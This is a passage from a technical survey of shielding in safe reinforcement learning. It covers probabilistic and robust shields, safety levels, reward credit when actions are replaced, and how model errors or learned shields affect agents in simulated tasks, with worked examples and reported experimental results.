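Memory is part of what makes permissive policies difficult. If the sets of allowed actions depend only on the current state, the designer can offer B in just one of the four steps and must choose that step in advance. A policy that remembers earlier actions can let the agent take B once, at whichever step it chooses. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the best sets is NP-hard even without memory.

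Relative thresholds have the same weakness. Heck and colleagues describe a run with three hazards in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, of which the agent can avoid the first two but not the last. The lowest possible risk is therefore 10%. Running into one avoidable hazard raises the risk to 19%, which is less than double, so a relative shield with r = 2 allows it. The shield allows the other avoidable hazard for the same reason, which brings the total risk to 27%.

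### Why counting the risks is not enough

In the four-step example, the shield could keep a running total of the risk. This fails when the state the agent reaches can depend on chance. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent arrives in one of two states with equal probability. In each state it has a safe action and an action that certainly leads to disaster, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5.

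A policy that acts dangerously only in the left-hand state has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, and so does a policy that acts dangerously only in the right-hand state. A policy that does so in both states is certain to end in disaster. When the agent chooses the dangerous action on the left, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with the first safe policy. If it allows the action, it has to block the dangerous one on the right, which interferes with the second. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield of this kind can enforce the limit and also leave every safe policy alone. Worst-case shields, where the limit is 0, can do both.

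A shield then needs an assumption about the paths the agent did not take. The *optimistic shield* of Heck and colleagues assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. It adds up the extra risk along the observed path, weighted by the probability of reaching each step, and permits only the safest actions once the sum would exceed the allowance. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it and keeps to the limit. In the two-state example, the dangerous action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either state. The shield allows it in both, and the total risk is 1.

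The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst about the other paths. It enforces the limit, but in experiments by Heck and colleagues it was no more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

They also build a shield that lies between these extremes. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices the agent tried to make, one by one, provided that even the riskiest policy it would then allow meets the limit. The result depends on the order in which choices are added. In the two-state example, the shield allows whichever dangerous action comes first and permanently blocks the other. The shield must also wait until an episode ends before it changes. If it could add a choice during an episode, it would allow the dangerous action on the left in some runs and the one on the right in others, which would make disaster certain again. The limit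 holds throughout, but a permissive shield can require a large record of past choices.

### A limit on the total risk

A different solution is to make the agent declare its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the state, the *safety level*, which is the highest probability of disaster that the agent may still run from that point on. It starts at η. Whenever the agent chooses an action a in state s, it also assigns a level q(s′) to every state s′ that might come next, subject to two conditions:

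1. The average of the new levels, Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′), is at most q.
2. Each q(s′) is at least β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′.

The second condition stops the agent from assigning an outcome a level that it cannot meet. In an unsafe state β is 1, so the agent must assign a level of 1 to every unsafe outcome. The agent may also choose at random between actions, and the first condition then applies to the average over its choice.

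In the four-step example, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it takes B, the unsafe outcome uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of the average, so the other outcome must get level 0, and the agent can take only A from then on. If it takes A, it keeps its level of 0.1 and can still take B later. The agent can therefore take B once, at any step. With η = 0.2, a first B leaves a level of (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.11, which is enough for a second B but not a third.

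In the two-state example, the agent must divide its risk before it knows which state it will reach. It can give level 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but it cannot give 1 to both because the average would exceed 0.5. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that observe only the agent's actions on the path it takes.

The total stays within η because, by the first condition, the expected level never rises, so it is at most η after any number of steps. Suppose we freeze each run's level when the run reaches an unsafe state, where the level equals 1. If more than a fraction η of all runs reached an unsafe state, the average level would exceed η, which the first condition rules out. This argument does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it covers training as well as later use.

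The guarantee holds only if the MDP is finite, the designer knows its safety-relevant transition probabilities, and β is at most η in the starting state. It covers the entire run, with no limit on the number of steps. For the drone in the endless wind, the risk over an entire run is 1, so the designer would have to give the flight an end, for example by adding the number of remaining steps to the state. Because η limits the risk of a single run, an agent with η = 0.01 may still have an accident in one out of every hundred training episodes.

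The ordinary recursion for β starts at 0 and climbs, so if it stops early, it understates the risk and the guarantee would fail. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a version that approaches the true value from both above and below. The best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies if β is exact. A slightly high β reduces the reward only a little, as long as some policy has a total risk strictly below η.

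They tested the method in six simulated settings, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. One was a 20 × 20 grid where the agent had to reach the far side of a lava field and 4% of its moves went in a random direction. Another was Pac-Man, where the model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agent kept to the limit throughout training in every setting. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on the lava grids, where the unshielded agent went straight ahead. It also collected more reward than two common algorithms that learn to respect a cost limit from experience. That comparison favours the shield because it had the exact transition probabilities, while the other two had to learn by trial what was dangerous.

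Later work tries to relax the need for exact probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) learns an estimate of the risk without using a model, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) keeps the safety level but calculates it for the worst probabilities within an interval around each estimated probability.

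## Does masking unsafe actions speed up or slow down learning?

A shield usually speeds up learning when unsafe actions would otherwise end most episodes before the agent finds any reward. It can slow learning or lower the final reward when it blocks a better route or removes experience the agent could have used. In the tests described so far, Jansen and colleagues' shield helped an agent win far more often in a small Pac-Man maze, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield slowed learning on the lava grids.

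### Why a fixed shield does not prevent learning

An agent can treat a shield as part of its environment. If the agent chooses "open" at level 95 and the shield keeps the valve closed, the result is the same as if the tank's valve never opened at that level.

Alshiekh and colleagues make this precise by combining the shield and the original MDP into a *product MDP*. Each of its states is a pair (s, g), where s is the environment state and g is the game state that the shield tracks. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions from this MDP, while a post-shield keeps them but gives each the same effect as its replacement. Either way, the next pair depends only on the current pair and the chosen action, so any algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in every MDP also finds the best policy in this one.

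That policy might still be worse than the best safe policy without a shield. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it isn't if the shield blocks only what it must. They study safety filters, which work like post-shields but also handle continuous states. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter executes when the agent chooses a, the filtered environment has these probabilities and rewards:

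```
P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))
r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))
```

The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best reward in the filtered environment is at least that of the best safe policy. It can't be higher, because the executed actions form a safe policy whatever the agent chooses. But if the filter blocks harmless actions, as when the tank's shield assumes a stronger pump than the real one, the agent learns the best policy that the shield allows, which may earn less than the best safe policy.

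Oh and colleagues also tested the method on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. The filtered agents had no violations during training and finished training performing as well as or better than unfiltered agents.

These results concern what the agent eventually learns, not how long it takes. As *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) points out, a shield doesn't ensure that the agent learns to solve its task. Many methods based on neural networks have no convergence guarantee for a shield to preserve.

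### When the guarantee fails

The argument requires that the agent can see the state the shield tracks. Suppose the tank is at level 50 with the valve open, and the agent chooses to close the valve. The shield allows this if the valve opened ten seconds ago, but keeps the valve open if it opened only one second ago. An agent that sees only the water level and the valve's position gets different results from the same action in what looks like the same state, so it is no longer learning in an MDP.

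Adding the valve's history to the agent's input solves this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the history is unnecessary if the shield can decide from the current label alone. The shield for the drone in the row of three cells, for example, looks up only the current cell.

The shield must also stay the same over time. A post-shield may pick replacements at random, but the probabilities must not change. Jansen and colleagues break this condition when they loosen the threshold during training, because an action that the shield overrode earlier may later go through. If the shield eventually stops changing, the argument applies from then on, provided the agent keeps exploring. Shields that learn from the agent's own data also have a trade-off between safety and exploration, according to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

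Even a fixed threshold may not keep a shield's replacement actions the same throughout learning. The library by Pranger and Könighofer lets a designer replace an unsafe action with the safe action that the agent currently rates highest. This disturbs the agent less, but its ratings, and therefore the replacements, change as it learns.

### Which action gets the reward?

With a post-shield, the environment may execute a different action from the one the agent chose. The agent then has to decide which action to credit with the reward.

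Suppose the tank is at level 95, the valve has been closed for a while, and the agent's estimates for "open" and "stay closed" both start at 0. The agent chooses "open", the shield keeps the valve closed, and the heater uses 2 units of energy, which gives a reward of −2. For simplicity, the agent considers only the immediate reward and overwrites its old estimates.

| Rule for the chosen action | Estimate for "open" | Estimate for "stay closed" |
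|---|---|---|
| Punish it, here with −5 | −5 | −2 |
| Give it the reward | −2 | −2 |
| Leave it alone and credit only the executed action | 0 | −2 |

When the shield overrides an action, Alshiekh and colleagues propose crediting the executed action with the reward and either penalizing the chosen action or giving it the same reward. Neither rule makes it safe to remove the shield after training. If "open" gets the reward, it looks as good as "stay closed", so the final policy may well include it. If "open" gets a penalty, the agent learns to avoid it at level 95 but may never have tried it at level 97. Other rewards may also outweigh a small penalty.

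Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, as does the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because that action produced the reward. But the agent still needs the shield with this method too. In the example, the estimate for "open" stays at its starting guess of 0, which now looks better than the estimate for "stay closed". The agent will therefore keep choosing "open", and the shield will keep replacing it. The agent must also ignore blocked actions when it estimates how good a state is, or the untested 0 will make level 95 look better than it is.

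Giving the reward to the chosen action follows from treating the shield as part of the environment. With the shield in place, choosing "open" at level 95 leads to a reward of −2. According to *RECREG* (2026), the earlier method Recovery RL works this way.

The best choice depends partly on the learning algorithm. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between on-policy algorithms, which learn from actions drawn from their current policy, and off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen in any way. Crediting the executed action suits off-policy algorithms better, because the replacement action comes from the shield rather than the agent's policy.

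Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of enforcing safety on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. On average, replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them or choosing the nearest safe action. Penalizing the agent whenever the shield intervened improved training further. But for continuous actions, their form of masking could only represent the safe actions as a box centred on the middle of the action range. It may therefore have excluded many safe actions, so the comparison doesn't show that masking is generally worse.

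A pre-shield avoids the credit problem because the environment always executes the action the agent chose. If a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the first, the agent rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4 and learns as usual.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in five simulated environments. In two of them, both grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In the 9 × 9 grid, it could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The 15 × 9 grid had a moving opponent. The shielded agents never broke a rule and tended to learn faster. Part of the gain came from extra updates. An agent that submitted a ranked list of three actions could update up to four estimates per step, one for each unsafe action on the list and one for the replacement.

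Penalties didn't help in the 15 × 9 grid. Only the agent with a list of three actions and no penalty found the best path, while agents with penalties or a single choice learned worse ones. But Krasowski and colleagues found that penalties helped, so the effect of a penalty seems to depend on the task and the algorithm.

A simulated car had to learn to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank task, the shielded and unshielded agents all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so considerably sooner.

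The exception was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent followed both rules, but its score was no different from an unshielded agent's.

### Drones, lava and adversaries

Könighofer and colleagues ran two tests with a package-delivery drone and averaged the results over five runs. Both used a pre-shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm. In the first test, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, and the shield was built on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward to the shielded agent, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time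 and with no violations.

In the second test, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The shield looked 20 steps ahead and used a risk threshold η of 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

| Setting | Route the drone learned |
|---|---|
| No shield | shortest and narrowest, with a fairly high risk of hitting a building |
| η = 0.03 or 0.05 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls |
| η = 0 | all the way around the building |

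The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the agent with η = 0. A moderate shield ruled out the riskiest routes but left a reasonably short one. The strictest shield forced a long detour, which lowered the final reward.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) obtained similar results in MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds that comes with their library. They again used PPO and averaged over five runs. In one world, the agent crossed slippery ground near lava, where it slid sideways with probability 0.1. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

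In the other world, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shield used η = 0 and accounted for the adversary's worst-case movements. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low. Shielding helped more here than in the drone test, where the unshielded agent caught up.

### When rewards are rare and the agent cannot see everything

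Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested shields on six harder tasks. The agent saw only part of the state and received a positive reward only for rare events such as reaching an exit. The designers had to know which transitions were possible, but not their probabilities. A *state estimator* used this knowledge to list every state the agent might be in, and the shield allowed only actions that were safe in all of them. Computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

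In the Obstacle task, the agent crosses a grid with hidden traps and is unsure of its own position. An agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average without a shield. With the shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after an average of about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore finds the reward before it has learned anything, which explains why the shield greatly sped up learning with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm.

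In the Avoid task, the agent has to cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots. Without help from the model, it learned to avoid the penalty for being caught by staying in a corner that the robots couldn't reach, instead of crossing the grid. Each step carried a penalty of 1, so its average reward was about −100, while the best policy gets 991.

The shield helped much less in the Evade task, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. An agent acting at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield often blocked no actions, and those it did block would rarely have led to a collision. The trained agent was only slightly better with the shield than without it.

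### Turning the shield off after training

A designer may want to remove a shield because it is too cautious, or because the agent is easier to verify without it. Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then turned it off either at once or gradually, by lowering the probability that it was active from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation, and the counts below are averages over the six tasks.

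| Setting | Violations during learning (5,000 episodes) | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Turned off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Turned off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Turning the shield off at once caused many violations, because the agent had never learned what the blocked actions do. All 1,867 violations must have come from the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. Even if all of its first 1,000 episodes ended in a violation, an agent that never had a shield would still have broken the rule in 54% of the last 4,000, so the shielded start helped a little.

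Turning the shield off gradually worked far better. The agent occasionally took an action the shield would normally have blocked and received the penalty, while the shield still prevented most such actions. Some of the reduction in violations during learning came from the shield still being partly active, but there were also far fewer violations after learning. There were still 27 violations, compared with none under a permanent shield. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield in settings where entering an unsafe state is unfortunate but not critical.

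### Where the savings come from

A shield reduces the number of actions to explore, but it also gives the agent knowledge that an unshielded agent lacks. Most of the tests above compare an agent that has a model of the dangers with one that has none, so they don't separate these two effects.

A smaller search can make a reward much easier to find. Suppose a robot has to pass through ten rooms to reach a reward. In each room, three of its four actions lead onward and the fourth drops it down a shaft. A robot that acts at random gets through with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With a shield it always gets through, so it finds the reward about 18 times as often. If only one of the ten rooms has a shaft, the robot gets through 75% of the time without a shield, so a shield lets it find the reward only a third more often. This is consistent with the small benefit in Evade, where the blocked actions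 rarely caused harm.

Carr and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the shield's knowledge. In the Obstacle environment, they gave an unshielded agent the list of possible states and the shield's current list of allowed actions as extra inputs. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations. The unshielded agent first had to learn what the extra inputs meant, which required trying forbidden actions and crashing.

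So the savings don't come only from having more information as input. But this was a single task, and the shielded agent still knew more, since the designer had in effect told it that blocked actions are never worth trying. The state estimator alone also sped up learning, though less than the shield did. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six tasks even without a shield. Much of the shield's benefit in these tasks therefore came from making up for hidden information.

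*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared masking with penalties in a strategy game and found that masking worked better. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) offers an explanation that applies to neural networks. When an action is invalid in many of the states the agent visits, training lowers its probability there. Because the network uses the same internal features for different states, the probability also falls in unvisited states where the action may be valid and useful. Masking avoids this because the agent never has to learn to reject invalid actions.

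Some shields also encode knowledge about the task itself. *Safety through Permissibility* blocks both unsafe actions and actions that can never be part of an optimal solution. This may speed up learning, but the gain from blocking useless actions isn't evidence of a safety rule's value. The rule in *Seaquest* against surfacing without divers arguably encodes task knowledge too, although it didn't improve the score.

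Masking can save samples, but somebody has to build the shield's model first. In tests, an agent with a shield based on a good model often does better than an agent with no model. But the designer could also use the model to train the agent in simulation first, and the tests don't show that masking is the best use of it.

### When a shield gets in the way

The drone with η = 0 earned less because its shield blocked a shorter route. More training can't fix this, since the agent can only learn policies the shield allows. If the route really is too dangerous, the safety rule makes the loss unavoidable. But if the shield blocks the route only because its model is rough, a more accurate model can recover the lost reward.

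In the Refuel task of Carr and colleagues, a rover with a small battery must cross a grid. The shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might run out of power. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached its goal, while the unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The difference disappeared with longer episodes, because the shielded rover had time for several attempts.

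Könighofer and colleagues add that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. A robot vacuum cleaner that has never fallen may not learn what the edge of a staircase looks like, and it could need that knowledge in a house where it has no shield.

A post-shield can also skew the data the agent learns from. If it always replaces unsafe actions with braking, the agent collects a lot of data about braking and little about the other safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that choosing the replacement at random from all safe actions spreads exploration more evenly, but also makes the agent act less often on what it has learned.

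## What happens when the shield's model is wrong, missing or too large?

If a shield's model leaves out something the environment can do, the shield may allow a fatal action even though its safety proof is valid. An agent without a model can learn one from experience, but it usually causes some accidents first. If a model has too many states to solve, the designer has to simplify it, which tends to make the shield block more harmless actions.

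### A missing transition

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner works in a hall that opens onto a landing, with stairs on the far side. From the hall, it can stay put or drive onto the landing. From the landing, it can reverse into the hall or drive forward down the stairs. The landing's floor is polished, so the wheels sometimes slip when the robot reverses, and it slides down the stairs. The designer didn't know this, so the model lacks the transition from reversing on the landing to falling down the stairs.

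| Action | Outcome in the model | Outcome in the real house |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | hall | hall |
| Drive onto the landing | landing | landing |
| Reverse from the landing | hall | hall or stairs |
| Drive forward from the landing | stairs | stairs |

The algorithm works backwards from the stairs. In the model, reversing always takes the robot back to the hall, so the winning region contains both the hall and the landing. The shield therefore lets the robot drive onto the landing. In the real house, both actions on the landing can end on the stairs. If the model had included the missing transition, the algorithm would have classified the landing as dangerous in its first round, and the shield would have kept the robot in the hall.

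The proof still holds for the model. Each state in the winning region has an action that can only lead back into the region. The robot can stay in the hall or reverse from the landing, so in the modelled house it would never fall. But the proof assumes that the model includes everything the environment can do, and it omits the wheel slip that can happen in the real house. If the wheels slip in 1% of attempts, the robot has a 63% chance of falling within 100 visits to the landing.

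Testing cannot fully solve this. If the designer puts up a barrier and the robot reverses 300 times without slipping, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a slip still runs from 0 to about 1.2%. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, samples alone can never prove that a transition is impossible. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the wheels either never slip or slip at least 1% of the time, 368 successful attempts in a row are enough to rule out slipping at the same confidence level. But the designer has to know this minimum in advance, and the method can miss any rarer event.

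The designer can also add the slip to the model as a precaution, but the shield would then keep the robot off the landing even if the floor turned out not to be slippery.

### The wrong state

Even a correct model doesn't help if the shield looks up the wrong state. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the user writes a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. If that function or a sensor is wrong, the shield returns the list of actions for a state the agent isn't in.

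If the gauge on the water tank reads 3 litres too low, it shows 93 litres when the tank holds 96. At that reading the shield allows the agent to open the valve, and the tank can then reach 102 litres.

If the designer knows the largest possible error, the shield can allow only the actions that are safe at every level consistent with the reading. With an error of up to 3 litres in either direction, a reading of 91 could mean 94 litres, so the agent may open the valve only up to a reading of 90. It may close the valve only from a reading of 7 upwards, instead of 4. This requires a reliable bound on the error, which is much harder to get for a camera and a neural network than for a gauge.

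### No safe action left

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a chain of states in which both available actions always lead to the next state, and the last state is a disaster. Once the agent enters the chain, it cannot avoid the disaster, so blocking one action just before the end achieves nothing. A shield that works backwards from the disaster classifies the whole chain as dangerous and blocks the actions that lead into it.

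An agent with a probabilistic shield can still end up in such a state by chance, for example when a gust pushes the drone next to the building. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* then allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the best available. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but the agent takes a larger risk than the threshold permits.

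Shields based on safety levels avoid this problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent that has followed their shield so far always has a permitted choice, as long as the environment behaves in ways the model allows. If even the safest policy exceeds the limit from the starting state, no such shield exists, and the designer learns this before the first trial.

### Hidden state

When an agent cannot see the full state, a shield like that of Carr and colleagues allows only actions that are safe in every state on its list of possible states. In the two-house example, the list contains both houses. The left doorway is unsafe in one house and the right doorway is unsafe in the other, so the shield blocks both, and the robot stays safe in the hallway but never cleans anything.

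The best solution is a safe action that provides information. If the robot can drive near a doorway and detect a draught from the stairs, the shield can remove one house from the list and unblock the safe doorway. If no such action exists, the designer has to supply the information.

Hidden state also makes the computation larger. With 20 states, there are more than a million possible lists of states the agent might be in, and a shield that plans ahead may have to consider many of them.

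### Shields learned from accidents

Without a model, a program can build a shield from the agent's own experience. Three methods from 2022 do this. All three allow actions whose effects are still unknown, because otherwise the agent could not explore, so they cannot reliably prevent the first accident of a new kind.

The simplest shield, by Shperberg and colleagues, stores every catastrophic pair of state and action in a table and never allows that pair again. Each pair can cause one accident before the shield blocks it, so a house with 50 such pairs could have up to 50 accidents. Several agents can share a table, so that a pair that causes an accident for one agent is then blocked for all of them.

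Shperberg and colleagues tested this in a grid where lava appeared at random. The agent with the table never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Ten agents with a shared table found the best policy about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate tables. However, two versions of a risk-averse algorithm made even fewer mistakes by hardly moving.

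The table doesn't generalise, so the agent couldn't use a mistake in one arrangement of lava to avoid mistakes in others. About 94% of the episodes had no lava, but there were around 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of it. The method also needs discrete states, enough memory and, most restrictively, immediate feedback on which action was catastrophic. In the chain of states, the catastrophic action is the one that enters the chain, and identifying it may take a simulator or an accident investigation.

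In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn an automaton from the agent's history. The algorithm merges two situations into one state if what followed them matches over a long enough sequence. If an action caused an accident in one situation, the shield can then block it in the other, where the agent has never tried it. A wrong merge can make the shield block a useful action.

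Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks and averaged the results over 30 runs. In a car-racing game, the number of training episodes in which the car spun off the road fell by about 77%, from 180 to roughly 41. In a 5 × 5 grid with a second robot that moved at random, the number of episodes with a collision fell by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623. The final controllers in the grid were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do, but the thousands of collisions in such a small grid suggest that reaching that point can take a long time.

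Their method assumes that the result of each step is fixed once the agent and the environment have chosen their actions. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, instead learn an MDP, which allows for chance. Their first shield permits everything. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new MDP from all the data so far and computes a new shield from it. During training, it assumes that an untried action leaves the agent as safe as before. For the permanent shield after training, Tappler and colleagues recommend assuming that untried actions are unsafe.

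In a medium-sized grid with pits and slippery tiles, the agents consistently fell into pits at first. The shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded ones took about twice as long. There were therefore probably several thousand falls before the shield made much difference to performance on the task. In other grids, with pits further from the best route, Tappler and colleagues found hardly any difference between shielded and unshielded agents.

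*Approximate model-based shielding*, which Goodall and Belardinelli introduced in 2023, replaces the automaton with a learned latent model, a compressed description of how the environment behaves. The shield simulates possible futures in this model to estimate the probability of a violation. It doesn't need a fixed number of accidents beforehand, but a model trained on data without any accidents has little basis for predicting one. The simulation adds further error, since 100 simulated futures will miss a danger with a 1% probability about 37% of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields based on sampling or latent models generally lack guarantees for finite data.

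### Robust shielding: a range for each probability

In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended their safety-level shield to models that give a range for the probability of each outcome. The calculation assumes an adversary picks the worst values within these ranges at every step. Even with these probabilities, the average of the safety levels that the agent assigns to the next states must stay within its current level.

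Suppose an action caused a crash in 10 of 100 tries, there is a harmless alternative, and the risk threshold η is 0.15. A shield that used the observed 10% as the true risk would allow the action. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, so the robust shield lets the agent choose it with probability at most 0.15 / 0.176, or about 85%. If there were 100 crashes in 1,000 tries, the interval would be 8.2% to 12.0%, and the agent could choose the action freely.

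The guarantee requires all the ranges to be correct. If there are n transitions and each range is wrong with probability at most α, all the ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − nα. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, α has to be 0.00005, which makes the ranges wider. With 95% confidence, the total risk then stays at or below η during and after learning. In the remaining 5% of cases, the shield may allow more risk than η.

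Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that for every policy that is safe under all probabilities in the ranges, the shield permits one that earns the same reward. This holds if the shield uses exact risk bounds and its abstraction keeps enough information. As more samples narrow the ranges, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe one.

The method allows for uncertainty only about probabilities. The designer still has to know which states matter for safety and which of them are unsafe. The designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability, as in the example of the slippery landing.

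The experiments used two versions each of three simulated tasks: managing a media player's buffer, crossing a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and playing Pac-Man against one ghost. The program took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state and aimed for 95% confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields:

| What the shield used | Result |
|---|---|
| True probabilities | reference for safety and reward |
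| Observed frequencies, treated as exact | often broke the safety limit with small or moderate samples, despite often earning high rewards |
| Ranges, with the possible transitions known | kept to the limit but earned less with few samples |
| Ranges, with only a minimum probability known | the same, but needed enough samples to identify the possible transitions |

With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed, as in a version of Pac-Man where the player's moves could slip. With many samples, agents with robust shields earned almost as much reward as agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

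These tests are too small to confirm the strictest limits. In one version of the bomb task, an agent that touched a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps, and it was allowed to break this rule in at most 1% of episodes. Each setting had three runs with 15 test episodes per evaluation, or 45 episodes in total. A policy that broke the rule in 5% of episodes would still have about a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a violation, so the proof is better evidence than the tests.

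The sampling is the main obstacle to using this method outside a simulator. The bomb grid has 225 states and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair requires 22.5 million samples, including repeated steps towards the bombs. On a real robot, those steps would be the unsafe exploration that a shield is supposed to prevent. When the samples come from a simulator, the guarantee holds in reality only if the ranges also contain the real probabilities.

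### Adaptive shielding: updating the ranges during learning

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, addresses this problem by collecting the data while the agent learns. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and it cannot jump to a chosen state to test an action. The program counts the outcomes of each action and, by default, recalculates the probability ranges and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the probability of a violation within 100 steps is at most 5%, assuming the worst probabilities in those ranges.

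The default method for updating the ranges works roughly as if the agent had already tried each action ten times with unknown results. Suppose a range starts at nearly 0% to 100%. After 20 real tries with 2 accidents, the lower end is 2 / 30, or about 7%, which assumes all ten imaginary tries went well. The upper end is 12 / 30, or 40%, which assumes they all went badly. After 80 real tries with 8 accidents, the range is about 9% to 20%.

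Suppose the designer accepts a risk of up to 20%, and an action's real risk is about 10%. The shield should allow the action, but it needs data from 80 tries to establish that the risk is acceptable. Until then, it blocks the action just as it would block one known to be too risky. The agent therefore can't make those tries, and more training alone may never correct the mistake.

The August 2026 method avoids this problem by letting the agent pick a random action from the full list, including the blocked ones, in 5% of steps. With four actions to choose from, the agent tries a particular blocked action in about 1.25% of its visits to the state, so 80 tries take about 6,400 visits and cause about eight accidents. In tests that restricted random exploration to the allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new ones. This made little difference in some environments, but in two of the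 five it prevented the agent from finding better routes.

An *optimistic* shield also encourages exploration. It uses the best probabilities in the ranges, so it would allow the action in the example from the start. However, the agent may take dangerous actions until there is enough data to show that they are dangerous.

The researchers tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and ran each one 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. In its first 1,000 episodes, the adaptive shield had no data and rated almost every action as too risky, so it mostly allowed only the actions closest to the safest one. Unlike the shields from 2022, it can reduce risk from the start because it begins with information about which transitions are possible. The first update improved its estimates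 the most, but it also temporarily lowered reward in some environments because the agent had to adapt to a very different shield.

How often the program updated the shield also mattered. In one environment, an ant had to get past a predator. In another, the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well that could pull it in. The table shows the average reward of the final policy and how often it was unsafe.

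| Episodes between updates | Predator: reward | Predator: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 | 9.7% | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 | 4.5% | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.06 | 4.0% | 12.92 | 8.2% |

Updating every 250 episodes gave the lowest reward in both environments, perhaps because the agent had to adapt to new shields too often. But no single interval was best in every environment. In a third environment, where the agent avoided sinkholes, updating every 500 episodes gave a much higher reward than updating every 1,000.

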